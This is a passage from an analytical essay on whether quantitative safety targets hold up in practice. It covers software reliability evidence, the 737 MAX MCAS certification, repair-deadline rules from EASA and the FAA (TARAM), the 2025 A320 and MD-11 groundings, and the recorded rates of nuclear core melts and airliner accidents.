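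But separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written by students at two universities, through a million tests. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Using several versions may still be safer than using one, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving independence at such low failure rates would require about as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

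Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts with almost no information about a system's failure rate, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the assessor should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours are therefore weak evidence about the next billion. After a feasible test, an assessor can be confident in a rate of one failure in a billion hours only if they were nearly that confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good engineering practice and combinations of evidence, and thought that these helped but were not enough to justify such confidence.

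When software controls an aircraft, the claim that a failure is "extremely improbable" depends partly on confidence in the process used to develop that software, and nobody can say what failure probability that confidence justifies. Regulators do not claim to have measured the software's failure rate. These papers do not show that aircraft software is unsafe, since a program could easily be good enough without anyone being able to prove it.

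### Combining proof with testing

Later researchers tried to use a different kind of evidence, which comes from careful design, review and mathematical proof. This evidence can give grounds for believing that a small program contains no dangerous errors. An assessor can then estimate the probability that the program is perfect in this sense, instead of the rate at which it fails.

Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) applied this idea to a system with a complex main channel and a simple backup that might be perfect. The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup contains an error is settled before a flight begins, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

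chance of system failure ≤ chance that the main channel fails × chance that the backup is imperfect

If the main channel fails once in 10,000 uses, and the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error, the system fails at most once in ten million uses. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support the figure for the main channel. This argument improves on assuming that two flawed programs fail independently. Its weakness is that the assessor is uncertain about both figures, and one misunderstanding of what the system needs to do could make both too optimistic.

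Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) showed how the same idea could strengthen the evidence from use. Suppose assessors are 90 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous error, so the chance that it will ever fail is at most 10 per cent, however long the fleet flies. Suppose it then completes a million flight hours without failing. A program with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a low rate will probably survive the next million hours too. The chance of a failure in those next million hours is at most about 2.6 per cent, whatever the program's failure rate. Without the initial confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb would put it at about 50 per cent.

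This approach suits the legal wording of the aviation rule, under which a catastrophe should not be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, but it doesn't show that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion. It also depends on someone flying the first million hours, and the 90 per cent figure is a judgment. Mathematical proof can support that judgment only up to a point, because it shows that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

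### How MCAS passed

A bad specification contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the MAX because its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. When the angle of attack appeared too great, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

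On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software behaved as specified, but that behavior was dangerous when the sensor was wrong. Investigators did not trace the crashes to a coding error.

Boeing classed a mistaken activation of MCAS as a major failure condition in normal flight, and as hazardous in a wider range of conditions that airliners rarely enter. It reasoned that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the control column and correct the position of the tail. They could also switch off the motor that moved the tail, though Boeing did not think they would need to.

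The single sensor was acceptable only because Boeing had classed the failure as major. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out the design, however reliable the sensor was. That ban does not apply to major conditions, for which the limit is one in 100,000 per flight hour. If the sensor had given a dangerous false reading exactly that often, the chance of a crash would have been below one in a billion per hour only if crews failed to recover in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. Nobody could have demonstrated that, and the FAA did not ask for it.

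Investigators found several problems with the classification. During development, Boeing had increased MCAS's power until it could move the tail more than four times as far as the original safety analysis stated. A manufacturer is supposed to update its functional hazard assessment after such changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *JATR Report to FAA Oct 2019* (2019), by a panel of regulators from several countries, describes a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. The panel asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences.

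The analysis also underestimated the effect of repeated commands. A single MCAS command had a fixed maximum, but the system could reset after the pilots corrected the tail and then push the nose down again. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the engineering blog Satcom Guru, argues that repeated commands effectively gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority, so the failure should have had a more severe classification. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft after the crashes, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands.

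The most serious error was in Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested the failure in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that would cause it. On the real flights, that reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB also criticised FAA guidance for letting manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

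Boeing had some evidence that a slow response could be fatal. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. The staff also found that Boeing had removed references to MCAS from material for pilots, so crews were less likely to recognise the failure that Boeing was relying on them to handle.

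Accounts differ on whether the method failed or Boeing failed to follow it. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Indonesia's investigators found that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the international panel put more of the blame on conduct, finding that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS.

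Both explanations have good support, and better conduct might well have been enough to prevent the crashes. But the method also had a weakness. The ban on single failures would have ruled out the design, but it applied only after somebody had recognised the failure as catastrophic, and that depended on a judgment about human behaviour. Lowering the numerical limit from one in a billion to one in a trillion would not have affected MCAS, because Boeing had not put the failure in the class to which the limit applied.

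According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), when Boeing redesigned MCAS it had to submit new fault trees and explain to a board of experts how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft related to those for individual systems. The FAA's 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and not to use pilots as a substitute for sound design.

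## What happens when aircraft in service miss the target?

Regulators usually let the aircraft keep flying and give airlines a deadline for the repair. Certification depends on predictions, such as how often a part will fail or how well crews will follow a procedure, and these predictions are sometimes wrong. A fleet can then exceed the certification limit of one in a billion per flight hour for weeks or months while airlines correct the fault.

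### From defect to deadline

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) explains in *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* when a defect makes an aircraft unsafe. If a system fails in service, the regulator assumes an unsafe condition unless someone can show, using observed failure rates, that the aircraft still meets its limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures. The burden of proof is therefore the same as in certification.

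If other aircraft are likely to have the same problem, the UK CAA must issue an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft, or to operate them differently. The CAA's *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives* makes the holder of the design approval, usually the manufacturer, responsible for proposing the remedy. The directive sets a deadline in flight hours, flights or calendar time.

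The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the FAA's three kinds of directive. An emergency directive requires immediate action. A second kind takes effect before the public can comment, and the ordinary kind takes effect after a public comment period. A board of FAA officials decides which to use, but only the head of the agency can ground a fleet. The FAA has no numerical threshold for grounding, and the National Academies think it should not have one.

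Grounding is rare partly because it stops a service that the public relies on. Under the European guidance on repair deadlines, regulators should consider that loss when they decide how much extra risk to accept. Airlines also cannot repair thousands of aircraft at once, and the manufacturer may still be designing the repair. A short period of high risk may matter less than it seems, because a defect that makes an aircraft ten times as dangerous for a month adds less to its lifetime risk than one that makes it 10 per cent more dangerous for 30 years.

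### The European allowance

The European guidance, GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, expresses that last argument as a formula. The formula starts from a whole-aircraft target of no more than one catastrophe from airworthiness causes in ten million flight hours, the same total that British regulators once divided among a hundred failure conditions. Over an assumed life of 60,000 hours, an aircraft that just meets this target has a 0.6 per cent chance of such a catastrophe.

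The guidance lets periods of waiting for a repair use up a quarter of that risk, and assumes that each aircraft will go through ten of them. Each period can therefore add:

10⁻⁷ × 60,000 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴

This is a chance of about one in 6,700 per aircraft. To find the time allowed, engineers divide it by the estimated rate of catastrophe from the defect:

average hours until repair = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ catastrophes per flight hour

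Suppose a control fault has occurred three times in 600,000 flight hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and engineers think that one in five such faults would destroy the aircraft. The rate of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the formula allows 150 flight hours. An airliner flying 3,000 hours a year flies that many in 18 days, which the guidance rounds to three weeks.

| Catastrophes per flight hour from the defect | Average hours allowed | Average days at 3,000 hours a year |
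| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 | 456 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 | 183 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 37 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 18 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 75 | 9 |

These are averages across the affected aircraft. If airlines work through a fleet at a steady pace, the average aircraft waits half as long as the last one, so the final deadline in the example could be about 36 days.

The reaction-time curve plots these values and falls as the defect becomes more dangerous. Without an upper limit, the formula would allow extremely dangerous flights as long as there were few of them. Slides on the guidance published by AEC, a Spanish quality association, put the limit at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. That is 20 times the target for the whole aircraft and 2,000 times the certification limit for one catastrophic failure condition. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is above the limit, the guidance allows only a return to base.

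The result depends on some rough assumptions. The slides use a life of 30,000 hours instead of 60,000, which halves every deadline in the table. The formula also assumes that a part is equally likely to fail at any age, so AEC propose a different calculation for parts that wear out. Their example is an engine component whose failures follow a Weibull distribution (a standard model of ageing) with a shape of 2.9 and a characteristic life of 470 hours. After 400 hours of use, the component is about 14 times as likely to fail in the next hour as it is after 100. An airline could remove much of the risk quickly by replacing the oldest parts first.

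### How the FAA estimates the risk

The FAA used to judge defects in service mostly by engineering judgement. In 2011 it introduced the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which measures the risk to the whole fleet and the risk to one person on board. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, in a draft revision, gives the fleet calculation for a fault with a constant failure rate:

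expected deaths = faults per flight hour × fleet flight hours × chance that a fault causes an accident × share of occupants killed × number of occupants

To calculate individual risk, which is the chance of death per hour of flight, engineers leave out the fleet's flight hours and the number of occupants.

Suppose a fault occurs once in a million flight hours on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day for another 25 years. The fleet will fly 73 million hours, so the fault should occur about 73 times. If one in 100 of these faults causes an accident, and an average accident kills half of the 180 people on board, the expected number of deaths is about 66. The fault adds only 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to each person's risk of death, but the FAA would want it fixed because the fleet will make so many flights.

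For smaller aircraft, the draft counts "weighted events" instead of deaths, so an accident that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. The FAA compares the results with these guideline values.

| Measure | 2011 handbook | Draft revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet risk over its remaining life, with no required repair | 0.02 weighted events for airliners, 0.04 for other types | 3 deaths if the aircraft holds at least 150 people, otherwise 0.02 weighted events |
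| Individual risk with no required repair | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Same |
| Fleet risk until the repair is complete | 3 deaths | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events; a third of that when preventing a second catastrophic airline accident |
| Individual risk that may need urgent action | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Same |
| Individual risk at which passenger flights should stop | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | Same |

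The first two rows help the FAA decide whether to require a repair, and the others help it decide how soon. In the example, the expected number of deaths would reach three after about 14 months. The FAA calls this a maximum and wants the repair as soon as reasonably practical. But it says it does not have to act on any of the values, because its officials may have little confidence in an estimate or may have other reasons to depart from it.

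Manufacturers must allow for uncertainty conservatively in certification, but under the draft handbook, FAA engineers should use their best estimate without adding a safety margin. If a fault has never occurred in T flight hours, they can estimate its rate as 0.693/T, the rate at which there would be a 50 per cent chance of seeing no faults in that time. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit would be about 3/T, more than four times as high. The FAA's reason is that inflated estimates could divert engineers from more dangerous defects. That makes sense for deciding which defect to work on first, but it is a weaker reason for using the lower estimate to decide whether passengers should keep flying on the aircraft.

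The draft also contains the stricter guideline for use after a first accident. The FAA published the draft for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement parts. The FAA does not appear to have adopted it. The agency's copy still has no issue date, and the accompanying policy statement, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, is also a draft. The 2011 policy would remain in force until the new one replaced it.

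Congress asked for the National Academies' review after the 737 MAX crashes. The reviewers found the basic structure of TARAM reasonable but seriously criticised how the FAA used it. The agency had only one recognised expert on the method. The guidelines were based on accident rates from 2002 to 2006. FAA engineers relied on judgement to deal with common cause failures, and had no proper way to assess how reliably crews would respond in a particular emergency.

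The National Academies were also concerned that the FAA compared a single estimate with the guideline, even though the uncertainty could be large enough to change the decision. Engineers sometimes varied one input to see how the estimate changed, but this does not show how far off the estimate could be if several inputs are wrong together. The Academies recommended measuring uncertainty where practical and studying whether independent experts should check important analyses.

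The draft handbook only partly answers this. It recommends testing alternative values for inputs when uncertainty is high, including for human reliability. But it advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs, and warns that setting them all to their worst values would give unrealistic results. That warning is fair, since the worst values may be very unlikely to occur together. Calculating the full range of uncertainty, as the reviewers wanted, would avoid this problem.

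### Between the two MAX crashes

The FAA's most controversial use of TARAM followed the first 737 MAX crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, in which MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive. The directive warned of a possible "impact with terrain", according to a briefing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), and told crews to use existing procedures. It did not mention MCAS, FlightGlobal reported.

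On 3 December the FAA completed an analysis predicting that, if the software was not changed, there would be 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft. Gizmodo reported a corresponding 2,920.9 deaths, or about 190 per accident. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the analysis assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds.

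The prediction was hundreds of times the 2011 guideline for requiring a repair, so the software was unsafe by the FAA's method. Boeing was already working on a new version. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime, and later said it had expected to make the changes mandatory by April 2019.

A rough reconstruction shows why this could seem acceptable. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 40 years, the full fleet would fly 576 million hours. The predicted rate was then:

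15.4 ÷ 576,000,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour

About 350 of the aircraft were in service that winter, together flying about 87,500 hours a month. At the predicted rate, that gives 0.0023 accidents and 0.44 deaths a month. Expected deaths would take nearly seven months to reach the guideline of three, and Boeing expected to finish sooner. Individual risk was also well below the level for urgent action.

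On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the type the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after completing another TARAM analysis.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety, as quoted in Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The agency replied that it had used TARAM's results to validate the November directive, and that TARAM was only one of several tools. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, who took office after the crashes, said the analysis had helped determine how quickly Boeing needed to fix the software. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process.

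### Wrong numbers or a wrong rule?

The assumption about crews was the largest error. If crews failed to recover from one false MCAS activation in 100, and nothing else could prevent a crash, the FAA's prediction implies about 2.7 false activations per million flight hours. The fleet flew roughly 350,000 hours between the November directive and the second crash, so about one false activation would be expected. One is known to have occurred, in Ethiopia, which suggests that the FAA's estimate of their frequency was reasonable. But the predicted chance of a crash in those four months was below 1 per cent.

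The FAA had reasons to doubt the assumption beyond the crash itself, which could have been very bad luck. MCAS had also misfired on the same Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, and that crew recovered with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. By December, one of two crews had lost control. Neither had seen the directive, which may well have helped later crews, but those two flights did not support a failure rate as low as 1 per cent. By the time the FAA grounded the MAX, it had suffered about two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The previous 737 model had about one per ten million.

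If the FAA had assumed that half of all crews would fail, the predicted accident rate would have been 50 times higher, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The expected number of deaths would have reached three in about four days, and individual risk would have passed the level for urgent action. The European formula would have allowed an average of about two weeks for a repair. No software repair would have been ready in time under either method, so both would have supported grounding the aircraft.

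Better inputs might therefore have been enough, but the rule itself was also flawed. It compared one number with a guideline and made no allowance for that number's dependence on an untested assumption about people in an emergency. A guess would have led to the same deadline as a well-supported estimate of the same value.

The fleet measure also allowed more time for the MAX because it was new and few were in service. With 350 aircraft, the three-death guideline allowed nearly seven months. With the full fleet of 4,800, it would have allowed about two weeks for the same defect, although the danger on each flight would have been identical. Acting faster when more people are exposed makes some sense, but engineers also know least about new types. In this case, the small fleet extended the time allowed for a defect that they had misunderstood.

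The 2011 guideline also had no special provision for preventing a second crash. Even with the FAA's original estimate, the draft handbook's limit of one expected death would have cut the time allowed to a little over two months, ending in January 2019 if counted from the November directive. The FAA would then have had to ground the aircraft, find a better temporary measure, or knowingly exceed its own guideline.

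With the FAA's figures, the European rule would have been more lenient. At 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour, it allows more than 5,000 flight hours per aircraft, or nearly two years. After the second crash, European regulators still grounded the MAX before the FAA did, which suggests they were not relying on such a calculation.

### Two fleets stopped in November 2025

Regulators acted much faster in two cases in November 2025. In one, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots, and several people were hurt. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer running a particular software version. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive covering about 6,000 aircraft. Airlines had to replace or modify the computer before each aircraft's next passenger flight, but could first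 fly the aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done.

Most of the aircraft needed only a return to the previous software, which took a few hours. Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed a fix by 1 December. The fleet had flown for four weeks after the incident while Airbus looked for the cause, but once a remedy existed, there was little reason to accept even a small risk.

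The reaction-time formula alone would probably have allowed much longer. Suppose the 6,000 aircraft had each flown 3,000 hours with the affected software, and one in ten such incidents would have destroyed the aircraft. One incident in 18 million hours then gives a catastrophe rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for which the formula allows about nine years. That would have been a poor guide because a burst of solar radiation can affect many aircraft on the same day, which an average rate does not reflect. EASA also warned that the fault could push an aircraft beyond its structural limits.

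The MD-11 case began on 4 November, when the left engine and its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing, came off a UPS cargo aircraft taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members as well as people on the ground. Four days later the FAA banned MD-11 flights until operators had inspected and corrected their aircraft, and within another week it extended the ban to the related DC-10.

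EASA had a quick repair to offer for the A320, but the FAA had none for the MD-11. It also had no procedure that a crew could be expected to use if an engine tore away at take-off. Fewer than 100 MD-11s remained in service, nearly all carrying freight, so grounding them affected the public far less than grounding a large passenger fleet would have. The FAA's draft policy allows it to issue a directive before a TARAM analysis in urgent cases.

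Investigators later focused on a spherical bearing in the pylon, according to FLYING Magazine's *Aviation Safety*. The NTSB reported in January 2026 that Boeing had written to operators in 2011 about four earlier failures of the part. Boeing had judged that such a failure would not endanger the flight. As with MCAS, Boeing had initially underestimated how serious the failure could be. A deadline can limit temporary excess risk only if someone has recognised that risk.

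In all three cases, regulators made decisions under considerable uncertainty, and the available remedy seems to have mattered as much as the estimated risk. EASA had a repair that took hours, so it could stop the A320s without much disruption. For the MD-11, nobody had a temporary measure they could trust. For the MAX, the FAA believed a reminder to pilots was such a measure, which made it easier to wait for the software fix.

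### Does temporary tolerance make the limit meaningless?

The certification limit is one in a billion, but the European guidance tolerates a defect 2,000 times as dangerous for an average of 75 hours. The FAA's individual limit for stopping passenger flights is higher still, at one death in 100,000 hours per person. If regulators enforce the certification limit strictly only before an aircraft enters service, a critic could say it looks more like an entry requirement than a cap on danger.

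The defence is that the danger to passengers depends on total risk, which is the rate multiplied by the time. An aircraft that uses the whole European allowance for one defect adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to its chance of a catastrophe, or 2.5 per cent of what the whole-aircraft target permits over the aircraft's life. The guidance also lets regulators compare the cost of a repair with the expected loss, but they must reject any option that would seriously breach the target in the long term. On this view, the target still limits the aircraft's lifetime risk, and the deadline keeps the risk added by a temporary breach small.

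This is a good defence of the principle, but the formula does not fully guarantee it. The allowance is based on ten periods of excess risk and does not change if an aircraft goes through 15, which would use 37.5 per cent of the lifetime target instead of 25. If the aircraft's other systems already use the whole target, the extra risk takes the total above it. Two defects can also await repair at the same time, each with its own deadline.

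Fleet size is a bigger problem, because the formula limits only the risk to each aircraft. If 5,000 aircraft each use an allowance of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.75, and the chance of at least one is about 53 per cent. The FAA's fleet guideline is much stricter for a large fleet. Its limit of three expected deaths corresponds to a 1.6 per cent chance of a crash if each aircraft carries 190 people. But the FAA may have many repair programmes running at once, and 60 of them at that limit would be expected to produce about one crash.

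Each approach partly makes up for the other's weakness. A limit on individual risk protects people who fly on a few very dangerous aircraft, even though the total risk across the fleet may be small. When the risk on each aircraft is slight, a limit on fleet risk keeps it from adding up to many deaths across thousands of aircraft. The FAA uses both limits, which makes its framework better on this point, although the framework failed in its best-known test.

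Neither limit works if the estimate is badly wrong. In certification, a manufacturer that cannot show that a failure is extremely improbable has to change the design. Once the aircraft is in service, an official's best guess can be enough to keep it flying, even after experience has just proved one of the manufacturer's predictions wrong. The critics' argument is strongest here, because the repair deadline depends on the same kind of judgement that has already failed.

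Setting deadlines from a cautious estimate would help. If the FAA had allowed for one crew in ten failing, instead of one in 100, the MAX would have reached three expected deaths in about 20 days. That was too short for new software, so the FAA would have had to decide openly whether to ground the fleet. This approach would also lead to more groundings that later turn out to have been unnecessary, so a regulator might reserve it for defects that could destroy a full airliner and where the only protection is an untested crew response.

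## Have the promised frequencies been achieved?

Airliners have probably met the target for system failures that British regulators set in the 1960s. Reactors have melted down more often than most safety calculations implied, though how much more often depends on which accidents one counts. Practical elimination has hardly any track record, because reactors designed under the rule have run for so few years.

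### Counting core melts

By January 2026 the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years, according to the IAEA. The agency does not publish a full list of core melts, so researchers compile their own. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight commercial reactors: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) adds three early accidents, including one at Fermi 1, a prototype near Detroit. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists ten, counting Fukushima as one. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, lists only three "significant accidents". After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated the rate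 from all past core melts.

| Source | Core melts counted | Reactor-years | One core melt per |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lévêque | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| Rose and Sweeting | Not stated | Not stated | 3,700 reactor-years |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | 20,551 (IAEA total) | 6,900 reactor-years |

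Most of the spread comes from whether small melts and prototypes are counted. The 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kg of fuel, and it is debatable whether it should be counted alongside Fukushima. The other dispute is whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Raju insists on three, because each reactor also adds its own operating years to the total. That is right for calculating an average rate per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three melts, so a test of whether bad luck could explain the record should count Fukushima once.

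Practical elimination concerns releases, of which there are fewer cases. Raju counts five reactors with large releases, including Three Mile Island, where the World Nuclear Association says the containment worked. Excluding it leaves four reactors in two accidents, or one reactor per 5,100 reactor-years. Finland's limit for new plants is one per two million reactor-years. That limit never applied to Chernobyl or Fukushima, so the comparison shows how much new plants have to improve on old ones, not that any plant has exceeded the limit.

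### Were the calculations wrong?

Lévêque puts the core melt rates in most safety studies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Over 20,551 reactor-years, those rates would produce about two core melts and about 0.2. If core melts are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of a record at least as bad as the real one is:

| Core melts counted, with Fukushima as one | If the true rate is 10⁻⁴ | If the true rate is 10⁻⁵ |
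| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (the industry's list) | 34% | About 1 in 800 |
| 6 (Raju's list) | 2% | About 1 in 11 million |

So the choice of list matters a great deal when testing a claim of one in 10,000, but neither list is compatible with a rate of one in 100,000 for the fleet as a whole.

Lévêque considers whether the experts' margins of error could reconcile their estimates with the observed accident rate. For the Surry plant in Virginia, experts in 1990 saw a 5 per cent chance that the true rate was above 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Lévêque mistakenly converts this to one accident in 769 reactor-years, which would put the observed rate inside the experts' range. The correct figure is about one in 7,700, and Lévêque's observed rate is six times higher, which puts it outside the range.

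A better explanation is that the studies left things out. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that specialists in probabilistic safety assessment say many studies cover only normal operation or events that start inside the plant. On this view, the method is sound, and critics are comparing predictions that cover some causes of accidents with a record that covers all of them. Fukushima fits this explanation. Safety studies generally assumed that outside power would return within 24 hours, but the plant went without electricity for 11 days. The official estimate of the probability of an earthquake above magnitude 8 was less than one in 50,000 a year, although historians had found six on that coast since 869, or about one every 190 years.

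This defence upholds the method but limits what its numbers can be used for. A frequency that excludes floods and earthquakes may be useful for comparing two pumps, but it isn't the frequency of core melts. Lévêque similarly argues that engineers carry out these studies mainly to find a plant's weak points, while outsiders remember only the single number at the end.

Raju goes further and tests manufacturers' figures for new designs, such as Areva's 7 × 10⁻⁷ for core damage in an EPR. The accident record rules out rates that low with overwhelming confidence, and Raju finds that this holds even if safety improved exponentially over time. But no EPR has melted down, and of the eight reactors on the list, only those at Three Mile Island and Greifswald were pressurised water reactors like the EPR. Both were much older designs. The argument works against claims of such rates for the existing fleet,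 but it is much weaker against the claim for the EPR, since a new design could differ from older ones by more than a smooth trend allows.

The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, cites an OECD finding that the calculated frequency of large releases fell by a factor of 1,600 between the earliest reactors and those now under construction. Dividing the observed rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ by 1,600 gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, close to Areva's estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the EPR. This agreement is weak evidence for Areva's estimate, because the factor of 1,600 comes from the same kind of calculation that is in dispute.

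### Fewer accidents, worse ones

Core melts are so rare that some researchers study a wider set of events. Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities of all kinds, including mines and fuel plants, and estimated the cost of the damage. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million declined from the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at two or three a year per 1,000 reactors.

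The median cost of an accident also fell after 1980, from $283 million to $77 million, but the extreme accidents did not become less costly. In the fitted distribution, the chance that damage exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−0.55), so accidents at least ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times as rare. Fukushima accounts for about 60 per cent of the damage in the database. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), an earlier analysis of 99 events, found that safety assessments understate the frequency of billion-dollar accidents by a factor of about 100.

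Wheatley and colleagues raise the possibility that better control prevents small accidents but leads to occasional huge ones. That would be a problem for a rule aimed at the worst accidents. But they also suggest that operators reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median accident size even if safety had not changed. The shape of the extreme end of the distribution also depends on only a few accidents.

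A 2015 forecast gave a 50% chance of a loss on the scale of Three Mile Island within ten years. The industry lists no such accident since, but the forecast gave that outcome a 50% chance too, so the record does little to test it. A later study by the same group, using more than 200 accidents, put the interval between such accidents at 10 to 20 years, according to ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*.

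Other statisticians reject the assumption that accidents are independent. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a model that gives more weight to recent years and found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk for the following year tenfold. An estimate that changes this much after one accident is based on very little data. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, found no consensus. Estimates based on past events were about 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, while those from safety assessments were about 10⁻⁶. For 400 reactors, these rates imply a major accident every 25 years and every 2,500 years, respectively.

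### What the quiet years show

Between the end of 2012 and January 2026, reactors ran for about 5,300 reactor-years without a core melt. The 3/T rule for clean records puts the rate in that period, with 95 per cent confidence, below

3 ÷ 5,300 ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

or one in 1,800. This doesn't even show that reactors have become safer. Up to 2012, Raju's list gives six accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. At that rate one would expect 2.1 more by 2026, and the chance of none is e^(−2.1), or about one in eight. To show a rate below 10⁻⁵, today's 415 reactors would have to run for more than 700 years without a core melt.

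New designs have much less operating experience. The IAEA's *Age Distribution* lists 62 operating reactors that are ten years old or younger, with about 364 reactor-years between them. That rules out only rates above one per 120 reactor-years. Even this overstates the evidence on practical elimination, because the rule entered the IAEA's standard in 2012 and some of these reactors were designed earlier. Showing from operating experience that they meet Finland's limit on large releases would take six million reactor-years, or nearly 100,000 years for all 62, so any belief that they meet it has to rest on the engineering case.

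### Airliners

Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. Eight of the accidents were fatal, killing 394 people on board. The five-year rate, which varies less from year to year, was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

The British target was one severe accident per ten million flight hours from all system failures combined. If the average flight lasts two hours, the recent record is one fatal accident per 11.2 million hours from all causes. At that flight length, the target would have allowed about eight fatal accidents from system failures in 2025, which equals the year's total from all causes. If the average flight lasts only one hour, system failures could have caused more than half of the fatal accidents of the past five years without exceeding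 the target.

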